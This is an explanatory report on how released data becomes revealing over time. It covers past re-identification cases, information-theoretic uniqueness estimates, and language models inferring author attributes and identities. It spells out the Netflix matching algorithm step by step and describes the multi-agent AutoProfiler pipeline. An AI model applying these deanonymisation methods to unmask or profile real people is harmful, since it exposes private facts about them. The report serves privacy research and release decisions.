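# Forecasting what future AI will infer from data released today

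## What does it mean for released data to become revealing later?

People and organisations routinely publish data about people, such as research files, court decisions, photographs and forum posts. Data that looks harmless when released can become revealing years later, when someone infers a fact from it that was previously impossible to infer or not worth paying to infer. By then the publisher usually cannot recall the copies. Deciding to publish data therefore involves predicting, explicitly or not, what people and machines will later be able to infer from it.

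*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) describes an online forum comment complaining about a nasty intersection on the way to work: "I always get stuck there waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no place, but GPT-4, a language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text), placed the writer in Melbourne because drivers there are known for hook turns. In a hook turn, a driver turns across the traffic from the outermost lane, which keeps the middle of the road clear for trams. Few places let cars do this. The researchers invented the comment but modelled it closely on real posts, and the real posts in their study dated from 2012 to early 2016, years before GPT-4 existed. Anyone from Melbourne could easily have made the same inference, but most other readers would have missed the clue.

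### The basic terms

A *release* gives people copies of data that the publisher can no longer control or delete. A hospital releases patient records if it posts them for download, but not if it only lets approved researchers analyse them on its own computers. A *sensitive attribute* is a fact about a person that could harm them if others learned it, such as an illness that an employer might hold against a job applicant. *Attribute inference* means working out a fact about a person that the data does not state, as GPT-4 did with the city. *Re-identification* means working out which person an unnamed record or text belongs to, such as linking the account behind the hook-turn comment to a particular nurse.

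*Linkage* is the matching of records about the same person in two or more datasets, such as a hospital record and a voter-roll entry with the same date of birth, sex and postcode. *Auxiliary information* is anything an attacker knows or can find outside the released data and can combine with it, such as a stalker's memory of when and where the victim got into a taxi. In this field, an "attacker" is anyone who tries to link or combine data in these ways, including an insurer or a curious neighbour.

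Linkage attacks vary in difficulty. *Anonymization*, a review of the field by Gadotti, Rocher and colleagues (2024), distinguishes exact matching, which needs identical values in both datasets, from robust matching, which tolerates errors and gaps, and from profiling, which connects records from different periods, such as one year's purchases with another's. All three rely on uniqueness. Once a table has enough columns, almost every row is unique, and an attacker who knows enough about a person can find that person's row.

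An attacker can learn a sensitive attribute without re-identifying the person's record, though. *A Precautionary Approach to Big Data Privacy* (Narayanan, Huey and Felten, 2015) gives the example of an analyst who narrows a woman's medical record down to ten candidates. If all ten contain a diagnosis of liver cancer, the analyst knows her diagnosis. If nine do, the analyst can make a very good guess.

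Language models can also reveal personal facts by memorising parts of their training text and reproducing them when given a suitable prompt. Staab and colleagues point out that memorisation endangers only the people who appear in the training text, whereas inference works on any text given to the model, including a comment written this morning. A developer who deletes a forum from the training data stops the model from reproducing that forum but does almost nothing to prevent inference, because interpreting the hook-turn comment required general knowledge of Melbourne's roads and no prior knowledge of the author.

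### What changes after the release

The released file stays the same, but the skill of models, the amount of auxiliary information available and the cost of examining each person change.

PCAST's *Big Data and Privacy* (2014), a report to the US president from a council of scientific advisers, warned that the algorithm for extracting a fact may not exist yet when someone collects the data. The report also explains that there is often something left to extract because sensors record more than their purpose needs. This happens partly because manufacturers reuse standard components. A home alarm that responds to gestures may contain an ordinary phone camera, which also records faces and the contents of the room, and these details stay in the recording even if today's software ignores them.

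Auxiliary information can grow without any progress in AI. The organisers of the Heritage Health Prize, a data-mining contest, released insurance claims without the patients' names. Later, in 2014, the US agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for older people, published physicians' names, addresses and the services they had billed. The Medicare file covered 2012, not the years of the contest. Narayanan and colleagues argue that if the years had matched, an attacker could have used the file to link contest records to particular doctors, then used patients' online reviews of those doctors to narrow down who the patients were. The contest's organisers could not have ruled this out in advance. Attackers can also link one dataset to a second, and the second to a third, until they reach one with names. Some auxiliary information disappears as websites close and people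 move house, but Narayanan and colleagues expect the rest to become more specific and more complete every year.

The fall in cost is the change that recent work on text has measured best. Staab and colleagues estimated that profiling people with a language model costs about a hundredth as much as using human labellers and takes 1/240 of the time. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used AI agents (language models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as web search) to find the people behind online profiles. They paid $1 to $4 per profile for work that could take a human investigator hours. If the investigator needed five hours at $50 an hour, ten thousand accounts would cost $2.5 million by hand and at most $40,000 with agents. An advertiser willing to pay $10 to attach a name to an account would find the agent worth paying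 for, but not the investigator. People with pseudonymous accounts, which use a persistent username that is not the person's own name, used to be safe mainly because looking for them cost too much. Lermen and colleagues call this protection "practical obscurity".

All of this favours the attacker, who moves second. The publisher chooses once which columns to drop and which words to black out, and can test the result only against attacks that exist at the time. An attacker who has the file can use any tools that have appeared since, and can try again the following year. Researchers who prove privacy guarantees model this as a formal game in which the attacker moves last. Attacks can succeed soon after release. Anthropic, an AI company, partly redacted its interviews with 125 scientists before publishing them in December 2025. By February 2026, two research projects had used language models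 to identify some of the participants, correctly as far as the researchers could judge.

Software makers also face attackers who act after a release, but they can issue a patch. Narayanan and colleagues explain why this fails for data. Computer users install a patch because it protects them, but someone who holds a dataset gains nothing by replacing it with a safer and probably less useful version, so "penetrate-and-patch becomes simply penetrate". The publisher may not even learn that a patch is needed, because people who re-identify records for bad purposes have every reason to keep quiet, and journals seldom publish the second use of a known method.

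How far ahead a publisher should look is disputed. Gadotti and colleagues describe a debate between formalists, who want definitions of privacy that hold more or less regardless of context, and pragmatists, who think anonymisation works only when it takes account of where the data goes and adds contracts, access controls and other safeguards. The pragmatists' argument is reasonable for data that stays inside an institution, but weaker for a release in the strict sense, because a publisher can hardly enforce a contract against a stranger who downloaded the file five years ago. Refusing to publish also has drawbacks. Narayanan and colleagues, who want to put the burden of proof on the publisher, count lost medical advances among the uncertain risks, and PCAST thought the benefits of large-scale data analysis could outweigh the new harms.

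### How weak clues add up

A single inference seldom identifies anybody. Knowing that someone lives in Melbourne, for example, leaves millions of candidates. Several weak clues together may identify a person, and the usual unit for measuring how much each clue narrows the search is the bit. A clue that fits a fraction *p* of the population supplies −log₂ *p* bits, so halving the group of possible people supplies one bit and cutting it to a quarter supplies two. Singling out one person among 330 million, roughly the US population, takes log₂ 330,000,000, or about 28.3 bits. The exact population hardly matters, since using the 341.8 million that WorldAtlas' *How Many People Are In The US?* gives for July 2025 adds only a twentieth of a bit.

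Cook (2017), in *Quantifying the information content of personal data*, calculates the information content of a ZIP code (the US postcode), sex and birthday. The last row of the table is a rough addition that assumes ages are spread evenly over 80 years.

| Clue | Share of people it fits | Bits | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | everyone | 0 | 330,000,000 |
| ZIP code of average size | 1 in 44,000 | 15.4 | 7,500 |
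| Sex | 1 in 2 | 1.0 | 3,750 |
| Birthday, without the year | 1 in 365 | 8.5 | about 10 |
| Year of birth | 1 in 80 | 6.3 | about 0.13 |

A remainder below one means the clues will usually fit only the person they came from. The clues total 31 bits, three more than the task requires.

The hook-turn comment fits the same scheme. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, calculates that identifying an unknown person anywhere on Earth takes just under 33 bits of information. Melbourne has 5.33 million people according to .id's *The top 50 largest cities and towns in Australia (2025 update)*, so knowing the city supplies between 10 and 11 bits and leaves about 22 to find. This overstates what the attacker learns, because it assumes the commenter is certainly in Melbourne. Cyclists make hook turns in many countries, and one of them could have written the comment. A doubtful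 clue shifts the odds without ruling anyone out, and an attacker who treats it as certain may exclude the right person.

The bits from different clues can be added together only when the clues are independent. A star sign supplies 3.58 bits by itself, in EFF's example, but none to someone who already knows the birthday. To someone who knows only that the person was born in December, "Capricorn" supplies 1.63 bits, because it fits ten of the month's 31 days. Similarly, if the hook-turn author also complains about a Melbourne tram line, the second complaint adds nothing about the city, though it may do a lot to help identify the suburb. Adding up the bits of every clue in a long posting history will therefore overestimate the danger.

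Averages can also understate how much a release reveals about some people. In 2007 the ZIP code 90210, in Beverly Hills, had 21,733 residents and 40203, in Louisville, had 452, so a ZIP code column revealed 5.6 more bits about each resident of 40203 than about each resident of 90210. Low Entropy's *Entropy and Privacy Analysis* gives a more extreme example, in which 100 people are divided into a group of 99 and a group of one. Publishing who is in which group causes an average loss of 0.08 bits per person, but the person alone loses 6.64 bits, which is full identification. This unevenness also helps explain why three spare bits do not single out everybody. Estimates of the share of Americans who are unique by ZIP code, sex and full date of birth range from 63% to 87%. To know who is at risk, a publisher needs the whole distribution of losses, especially the largest ones.

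### Cheaper inference and new inference

Future models will draw two kinds of inferences from today's data, and a publisher can prepare for one much better than the other. In *cheaper inference*, a model does work that a skilled person could already have done but that nobody would have paid for. In *new inference*, a model finds something that no person can see in the data, such as a trait that specialists cannot detect in a medical scan. PCAST made much the same distinction in 2014, between latent information that a data holder can extract by spending resources on analysis and latent information that may become knowable only once somebody invents the algorithm.

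So far, AI has mostly made it cheaper to draw inferences from text that skilled people could already draw. Lermen and colleagues state that their agents used the same signals a skilled investigator would recognise, and that the advance was in lower cost. A publisher can therefore give a sample of the file to a good investigator, allow as many hours as the work takes, and assume that anything the investigator finds will one day be available to anybody for a few dollars, which leaves mainly the price to forecast.

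A publisher has no test for what future AI will newly infer from a dataset. If ten radiologists find nothing in a scan, a future model might still find something. The publisher has to rely on weaker evidence, such as past cases in which similar data revealed more than expected, or on an argument about what the data could contain in principle.

The boundary between the two kinds is not sharp. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction, sorting 321 documented incidents by whether AI worsened a known privacy risk, for example by increasing its scale or intensity, or created a new one. It lists identification among the risks that AI creates, but also uses identification from low-quality images as its example of a risk that AI only worsens. Text has borderline cases too. Staab and colleagues found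 that models inferred from the text alone several attributes that human labellers could determine only with extra information. And a person could check any one of ten thousand faint clues in somebody's posts, but could not weigh them all against each other. A publisher should count that last case as new inference, because an investigator working through a sample would miss it.

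## What happened to data that was released as anonymous in the past?

Organisations have often deleted the names from records about people and released the rest as anonymous, and outsiders have often put some of the names back. Researchers repeatedly cite five cases. In four, the attackers used only methods and auxiliary information that already existed on the day of release. The fifth, an attack on Netflix's film ratings, needed a new method, but two researchers produced it within weeks.

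### Massachusetts hospital records (1997)

In the mid-1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which arranges health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, gave researchers a file of claims from about 135,000 patients. It had deleted names and addresses but left in each patient's ZIP code, date of birth and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, looked for the record of the state's governor, William Weld, who had publicly vouched for the file's privacy. She paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, Weld's home city (Sweeney, 2000, *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*). The list gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters, and the last three were also in the claims file. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, quotes the legal scholar Paul Ohm as saying that six people in Cambridge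 had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code.

Joining two tables on shared columns was routine and the public could buy the voter list, so the attack only needed someone to try it. Weld was also an unusually easy target. He had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis of influenza. Barth-Jones points out that those reports were enough to find his record without the voter list.

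Sweeney identified one patient. Barth-Jones estimates that about 29,000 of Cambridge's roughly 100,000 residents could have been matched the same way if they were in the hospital file. The case led to stricter US rules for health data, which took effect in 2003 under the HIPAA law, but the rules could not affect copies that researchers already had.

### AOL searches and Netflix ratings (2006)

In August 2006 the internet company AOL posted the web searches of more than half a million customers. It had replaced each username with a number, so each person's searches were still grouped together. Within days two New York Times reporters had identified searcher No. 4417749, a woman in Georgia, by following up searches that mentioned her town and people with her surname. This took patient reading but no new method or data, and language models can now do that kind of reading with little human effort.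 AOL took the file down almost at once, but other people had already copied it and put it back online. Nobody knows how many other customers could have been identified the same way.

Netflix, then a DVD rental service, released 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers in October 2006 and offered $1 million for a better recommendation algorithm. It had removed everything except the ratings, their dates and a number for each subscriber. Netflix assured contestants that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves, because the file was only a sample and Netflix had altered some of the data. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, found very little alteration. They located two acquaintances in the file and compared the entries with the ratings each person had really given. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one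 and 5 of 229 for the other.

The two researchers circulated the first version of their attack that same month. It works as follows.

1. The attacker lists what they know about the target, for example eight films with approximate ratings and viewing dates.
2. The attacker compares this list with every subscriber's record, film by film. An exact rating earns 1 point, and a rating one star off earns about 0.51. An exact date also earns 1 point, and a date two weeks off about 0.63.
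3. Rare films weigh more. The attacker divides the points for each film by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings counts two and a half times as much as one with 100,000.
4. The attacker adds up the points to get one score per subscriber.
5. The attacker accepts the top scorer only if the gap to the runner-up is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores. Otherwise the attacker concludes that the target is probably not in the file.

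In symbols, a subscriber's score is Σ (1/log *n*) × (e^(−|Δrating|/1.5) + e^(−|Δdays|/30)), where the sum runs over the films the attacker knows about and *n* is the number of subscribers who rated each one. Because points decrease gradually as the differences grow, a few wrong facts don't prevent a correct match. Comparing the top score with the runner-up addresses Netflix's argument about sampling. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this by deleting the target's record and running the search again, and the algorithm usually returned no match, which was correct.

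An attacker who knew eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and their dates to within 14 days could single out 99% of the records. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68%. Without any dates, an attacker who knew six out of eight films outside the 500 most popular could single out 84%.

Narayanan and Shmatikov also proved a bound that helps explain why so few facts are needed. Suppose every wrong record disagrees with the target's on at least half its items. The probability that a wrong record matches the target's on all *m* randomly chosen items is then at most 1/2^*m*, so a file of *N* records yields on average at most *N*/2^*m* false matches. Getting this bound below 0.01 for the Netflix file takes 26 items, and doubling the size of the file adds only one more. Real viewing histories differ from each other far more than the bound assumes, so eight films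 are usually enough.

These percentages apply to an attacker who already has the facts. To see whether such facts were publicly available, Narayanan and Shmatikov took a few dozen people who had rated films publicly on the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) and matched two of them to records in the Netflix file. The best match scored 28 standard deviations above the next-best candidate for one person and 15 for the other, but no more than 2 for almost everyone else. Nobody confirmed either match, but gaps that large are unlikely to be coincidences. One of the two people had privately rated films on Netflix that hinted at political and religious views, which the public ratings did not reveal.

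Netflix kept the file available for the contest, which ran until 2009, and copies still circulate. Withdrawing it earlier would have done little to protect the two people already identified. Narayanan and Shmatikov explain that once someone has linked a viewing history to a name, any new pseudonymous account that discusses the same films can be traced to that name.

### New York taxis (2014) and Australian medical bills (2016)

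In March 2014 New York City's taxi regulator answered a freedom-of-information request with records of about 173 million trips. The recipient put them online, and the city had no way to recall the copies. The regulator had run each taxi's and driver's licence number through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same meaningless-looking output. But the numbers were so short that only a few tens of millions were possible. In June a software engineer, Vijay Pandurangan, hashed all of them and looked up the originals, which exposed the drivers throughout the file. In September Anthony Tockar, a data analyst, used already public press photographs of celebrities getting into taxis to find their trips, and learned where a handful of them had gone and what they had paid. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx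 and de Montjoye, 2019) cites later research that also singled out individuals in the taxi data.

The Australian Department of Health took more care. On 1 August 2016 it published the medical and pharmaceutical bills of a tenth of the population, with medical services going back to 1984. According to the privacy regulator's report, OAIC's *Publication of MBS/PBS data* (2018), the department encrypted patient and doctor ID numbers, gave only years of birth and four broad regions, and removed very rare services and patients over 100. It also shifted each patient's dates by up to 14 days, but it shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount, so the number of days between two operations or two births stayed exact.

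Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague describe in *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) how they broke the encryption of the doctors' numbers. They guessed the algorithm from an outline of the method that the department had published, then reversed it. They later learned that people on Twitter had been discussing the same weakness for weeks. According to OAIC, the method was based on one from the mid-1990s, and a government agency had used a similar approach since 2005 for data it supplied to approved research organisations. The weakness was therefore about twenty years old, and it came to light five weeks after the data became public.

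Finding patients required no decryption. Teague first searched the file for herself. It contained 17,310 women born in her year. Of these, 59 had given birth in the same two years as she had, and 23 of those 59 lived in her state. None matched the exact dates of her children's births, so she was not in the sample. If she had been, a short public biography would have been enough to identify her. More than 55,000 mothers in the file had a unique combination of birth year and approximate dates of their children's births. The team then searched the file for politicians, athletes and other people, using details from news stories and Wikipedia. The 43 searches produced seven unique matches, and the team thought three or four were probably right.

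One convincing match turned out to be false. The team found a man of the right age who had taken a tuberculosis test around the time a senator was diagnosed, but national billing statistics then showed four such tests in that state, age group and period.

The department took the file offline on 8 September, the day it heard about the broken encryption, but people had already downloaded it about 1,500 times. Teague told iTnews, in *Health pulls Medicare dataset after breach of doctor details*, that she had agreed to keep the decryption method secret while copies might still be circulating. Withdrawing the file prevented further downloads from the official site, and secrecy may have slowed anyone who already had it, but neither protected patients from someone who matched dates. The government also tried to make re-identification a crime but failed, according to *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want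 to Get Off* (2019). Culnane and colleagues doubted that such a law would stop a health insurer from quietly matching its customers by their yearly bills. Nearly 900,000 of the 2.1 million patients with records in 2014 had a total benefit that nobody else in the file shared.

### How long the attacks took

| Release | Released | Attack | Delay | What the attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts hospital records | after May 1996 | 1997 | under two years | someone who tried |
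| AOL searches | August 2006 | August 2006 | days | someone who tried |
| Netflix ratings | 2 October 2006 | October 2006 | weeks | a new method |
| New York taxis: drivers | March 2014 | June 2014 | three months | someone who tried |
| New York taxis: passengers | March 2014 | September 2014 | six months | someone who tried, with existing photographs |
| Australian bills: doctors | 1 August 2016 | by 8 September 2016 | 38 days | someone who tried |
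| Australian bills: patients | 1 August 2016 | by December 2016 | four months | someone who tried |

Most of these delays measure how long it took for a competent person to take an interest. They show almost nothing about how fast inference improves, because the attackers already had the tools they needed. Even the Netflix method used only ordinary arithmetic and could have been developed years earlier if such a file had been available. The table also can't include failures that haven't happened yet. If a model built in 2035 extracts private information from a file released in 2016, the delay will be nineteen years, but today that file still counts as safely anonymized.

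### How many people are unique

A publisher can estimate how many people a release exposes, without trying to identify anyone, by counting the people who have a unique combination of facts that an attacker might know. Sweeney used 1990 census data to estimate that ZIP code, sex and full date of birth single out 87% of Americans. Replacing the ZIP code with the town lowered the figure to 53%, and using the county lowered it to 18%.

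Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not fully explain the gap, but suspected the 1990 data. The complete 1990 census tables could not be searched by ZIP code, and the smaller searchable sample grouped ages into five-year bands. Golle's method is also easier to check. If *n* people of the same sex and birth year live in one ZIP code, and births are spread evenly over the year, the chance that any one of them shares a birthday with none of the others is (364/365)^(*n*−1). That chance is 62% for a group of 174 people and 6% for a group of a thousand, such as students in a university town.

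An attacker who finds a unique record still needs a list of names to identify the person. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports a test in which Sweeney's team tried to name about 579 volunteers in a public genome project who had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team named 241 of them, or 42%, and the project confirmed 97% of those names, counting nicknames as matches.

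Adding more facts quickly makes nearly everyone unique. Rocher and colleagues estimated that 99.98% of Americans would be correctly re-identified from 15 demographic attributes, based on a 5% census sample from Massachusetts. Their model estimates the probability *p* that a random person has a given combination of attributes, then calculates the chance (1 − *p*)^(*n*−1) that nobody else in a population of *n* has it. It treats people as independent draws from one distribution and models the relationships among the 15 attributes only through their 105 pairwise correlations. The result also assumes that the attacker knows all 15 attributes and that they are correct in both the attacker's information and the file.

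Rocher and colleagues tested the model on 210 populations whose true uniqueness they could count. Its estimates were off by 1.8 percentage points on average, and no test population was more than 96% unique. The decimals in 99.98% therefore mean little, but it is fair to say that an attacker who has all 15 facts could identify nearly everyone.

### Does de-identification work?

De-identification means removing details from a record, or making them less precise, until the record no longer identifies a particular person. Its defenders think the famous cases of re-identification have unfairly damaged its reputation.

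Barth-Jones first questions the match to Weld, because the Cambridge voter list covered only 55% of residents and another man with Weld's birth date could have lived in the same ZIP code without appearing on it. Assuming 150 to 174 men of Weld's age lived there, Barth-Jones puts the chance that Weld was the only one with that birthday at 62% to 66%, and concludes that the match had about a one-in-three chance of being wrong. This overstates the doubt, because it counts registered men, whom the list had already ruled out. If a third of the 174 were unregistered, as among Cambridge adults generally, Weld's chance of being unique rises to about 85%. Even if a second man had shared his birthday, the match would still have had an even chance of being right. Rocher and colleagues allow for that even chance but don't exclude the registered men, and they put the chance that Sweeney had the right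 record at 77%. Barth-Jones is still right that a unique match is not proof, as the false tuberculosis match showed.

The defenders have a stronger case when data is prepared to a proper standard. HIPAA's "Safe Harbor" option requires the publisher to remove 18 kinds of detail, including full dates and all but the first three digits of the ZIP code. Barth-Jones calculates that Weld would have been hidden among some 7,300 men under this standard. In a US government test in 2011, a team of statisticians bought commercial data, used it to try to identify about 15,000 patients in a file prepared this way, and correctly identified two.

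El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011), in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*, found 14 attacks that had actually re-identified people. On average the attackers identified 26% of the records, but most of the studies were small and just two of the 14 files met an existing standard for de-identification. Only one of those two contained health data, and attackers identified two of its 15,000 patients, a rate of 0.00013. The reviewers had a stake in the answer because they did paid consulting on de-identification. El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015), in *Correction*, added that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics.

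Barth-Jones cites law professor Jane Yakowitz's work on how much knowledge society would lose if excessive caution led publishers to stop releasing de-identified data. He adds that verified attacks have harmed very few people, if any, while nearly everybody has benefited from research using the data. Yakowitz and Barth-Jones argue in the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Risk of Re-Identification through Health Data* that the danger to patients is small.

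Ohm had made the opposing case in 2010, in *Broken Promises of Privacy*. Ohm argued that data can be useful or perfectly anonymous, but not both, and that every successful match gives the next attacker more information to use. Arvind Narayanan and Edward Felten replied to another defence of de-identification in *No Silver Bullet* (2014). They objected that low estimates of risk come from assuming an attacker who knows only a few chosen fields. They also thought it meaningless to calculate a success rate from a demonstration, because researchers stop when they have made their point. In the Netflix study, for example, Narayanan and Shmatikov identified two people out of 480,189, but they had tried only a few dozen IMDb users, to respect the site's terms of service.

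The government test has the limitation that Narayanan and Felten describe, because its attackers used a commercial database, not knowledge of anyone's illnesses. Sweeney told Health Data Management, in *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, that any unique combination found in both a named and an unnamed file can be used to match records, even if it isn't demographic. The Netflix file had no demographic columns.

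Culnane and colleagues answer the objection about incomplete data in a similar way. An attacker can sometimes learn from a second source that a combination of details is unique in the whole population. The researchers found 4,919 unique entries in national billing statistics that had a consistent record in the 10% sample. Anyone who knew one of those patients could be sure of the match. The OAIC judged the risk to any given patient extremely low, which is compatible with a high risk for the few thousand whom somebody knows well enough.

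Coarsening works reasonably well for a short table in which each person has a few broad attributes, but badly for long histories of purchases, films or treatments, because the publisher can't tell which entries an attacker will know, and coarsening all of them ruins the data for research.

### What base rate the cases support

Published attacks can't show what share of anonymised releases eventually fail, because nobody has counted the releases that were never attacked or were attacked in secret. El Emam and colleagues expect attacks with poor results to go unpublished, which would make their average of 26% too high. They also repeat an anecdote about a banker who matched loan applications to a cancer registry, and someone who succeeds at that has good reason to keep quiet. Even ignoring these biases, the 95% confidence interval around their average runs from 5% to 48%, and for health data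 alone from 0% to 74%. The evidence has grown slowly since. In 2025, *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* still relied on the review's six attacks on health data and on the single rate of 0.00013.

The chance that somebody is identified from a release is the chance that someone tries multiplied by the chance that they succeed. The past cases don't help estimate the first factor, but they support two rough figures for the second. For a detailed file about individuals that anyone can download, a publisher should assume that a skilled person who tries is close to certain to identify somebody, probably within months. For a short table coarsened to the HIPAA standard, the best available figure is two patients identified out of 15,000, though a true rate as high as five in 10,000 could have produced that result by chance. Both figures come from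 attackers using the tools of 1997 to 2016, so a publisher releasing data today should treat them as minimums.

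## What can language models infer about the author of an ordinary text?

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. The next word depends partly on who is writing, so a model predicts better if it can infer something about the author. *Truesight*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that an economist writes differently from a high-school student, and that a model has to learn the difference even though nobody trains it specifically to identify authors.

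Suppose a text breaks off at "the suitcase is in the", and a British writer would continue with "boot" 40% of the time while an American never would. If the author is equally likely to be either, the best estimate of the probability of "boot" is 20%. If the author wrote "colour" earlier and is therefore 95% likely to be British, the best estimate is 38%. In general, P(word | text) = Σ P(*a* | text) × P(word | *a*, text), where the sum runs over kinds of author *a*. Estimating the first factor, the probability that the author is of kind *a* given the text, is attribute inference. Training favours models whose predictions come close to this sum, whether or not they calculate it explicitly.

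Models also learn which attributes tend to go together. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 partial census records of 1,000 immigrants in New York and asked it to fill in a missing attribute. For birthplace, income and sex, GPT-4 nearly matched software trained for the task on about 100,000 other records.

### The first systematic test

The hook-turn example comes from the first study to measure this ability systematically. Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 users of Reddit, a discussion site divided into topic forums called subreddits. They looked for eight attributes: age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status.

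The researchers didn't have the true answers, so they read every profile themselves and recorded what they could work out, which took about 112 hours. They could see which subreddit each comment came from and search the web for difficult clues, while the models saw only the comments. For the main test, the researchers kept the 1,066 answers they were at least "quite certain" about and gave each of nine models three guesses per attribute.

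GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 was right 51% of the time with its first guess, and the largest 66%. Size only roughly predicts accuracy, though. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models usually do better within one family, but a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

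The 85.5% measures agreement with people who had read the same comments. A second researcher checked about a quarter of the data and agreed on 222 of 246 answers, so the answers were consistent, but they could still be wrong. For example, a remark about nursing might lead two researchers and a model to guess incorrectly that the writer is a woman.

The figure also covers only the attributes the researchers could work out. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible answers, and the test used 1,066 of them, or 26%. GPT-4's correct first guesses therefore covered about 22% of the 4,160. It may also have been right about some of the other 74%, but nobody could check. The researchers also chose subreddits where people were likely to reveal personal details, so a random sample of comments would probably reveal less.

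Some attributes are easy to guess without reading the text. On a forum where most users are men, "male" is usually right. Allowing three guesses makes accuracy even easier to inflate, because they cover all or most of the possible values when an attribute has only three or four. For this reason, *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) treats the first guess as the more meaningful measure. In its partly synthetic conversations, the first guess was right for 76.5% of 2,166 inferred attributes, and one of the three guesses was right for 94.3%.

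Staab and colleagues ran one test that avoids both problems. PAN, a yearly contest in analysing texts, had supplied sets of 100 tweets, each labelled with its author's sex. Half the authors were men and half were women. GPT-4 was right for 1,715 of 1,900 authors, or 90%, where guessing at random would give 50%. The contest's best entry, a specialised program, had reached 82% on a comparable sample. So, at least for sex, GPT-4 was inferring something from the text.

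### Newer models and better methods

Developers have long since replaced all nine of those models. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), Du, Li and colleagues tested later ones, including GPT-5, with a different method. Their system, AutoProfiler, divides the work among four agents. One plans, one fetches a user's posts in batches of ten, one extracts personal details, and one compares these with the profile so far and resolves contradictions. AutoProfiler has no fixed list of attributes to look for, so if someone wonders whether they would fit into a Miata, a small sports car, it can record that they are probably tall.

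AutoProfiler, running on GPT-4, inferred an average of 86 attributes per person for 250 very active Reddit users, who had an average of 857 comments each. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes and accepted every one to which the system had given a high confidence score, but this again shows only that readers of the same text agreed.

Their test on Twitter is more convincing. Software first masked the names, places, organisations and numbers in the tweets of academics and PhD students, and the researchers then compared AutoProfiler's inferences with these people's own web pages and professional profiles. With GPT-5, 90% of the inferences about academics and 91% of those about PhD students were right. GPT-5 came out after the researchers collected the tweets, so its training data might have included some of them, but GPT-4 did almost as well, with 88% and 90%. These percentages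 measure precision, so they don't show how many facts the system missed.

Du and colleagues also used invented comments with known answers to compare AutoProfiler with the single prompt that Staab and colleagues had used. The table shows the share of correct answers alongside the original Reddit results.

| Attribute | Real comments: GPT-4, one prompt | Invented comments: GPT-4, one prompt | Invented comments: GPT-5, one prompt | Invented comments: GPT-5, AutoProfiler |
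|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 98% | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| Birthplace | 93% | 88% | 89% | 95% |
| Relationship status | 92% | 79% | 82% | 93% |
| Location | 86% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Age | 78% | 69% | 72% | 85% |
| Occupation | 72% | 74% | 78% | 98% |
| Education | 68% | 73% | 75% | 84% |
| Income | 63% | 67% | 68% | 79% |

On the invented comments, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 raised the average across the eight attributes from 78% to 80%, while keeping GPT-4 and replacing the single prompt with AutoProfiler raised it to 87%. A publisher who tests a dataset by asking a chatbot one question about it will therefore underestimate what the same model can already do. AutoProfiler is also cheap, taking about 30 seconds and $0.59 per Twitter user with GPT-4.

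### Recognising the author

Models can sometimes name the author of a text rather than only infer attributes. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, described giving her unpublished drafts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and asking who had written them. It named her from 125 words of a political column. It also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. A friend repeated the tests on another computer, in case Claude was reading her account details, and got the same answer.

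Other writers tried it too. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (2026) got the right name for three short unpublished passages, including an email about the fans in a dance hall. ChatGPT and Gemini also got all three, but none of the models recognised Kaufman's college application drafts from 2003. According to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), the columnist Megan McArdle was identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel.

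Justis Mills reports the opposite experience in *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*. Mills has posted online for over ten years but has few readers. Claude couldn't name Mills even from a whole published post that accidentally included the blog's title. Mills suspects that the model matches a text to the best-known writer in that style. Piper's tests give this some support. When she pasted in a friend's chat messages, Claude attributed them to Piper and to another member of the same chat group. But Claude reliably identified Stevens (2026), who claims in *Claude knows who you are* to be one of the most minor writers on the internet.

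These reports can't settle the question because the writers mostly tested their own work. A model that answered "Kelsey Piper" for every essay in her style would have passed most of her tests. People also have more reason to report the result when a model identifies them.

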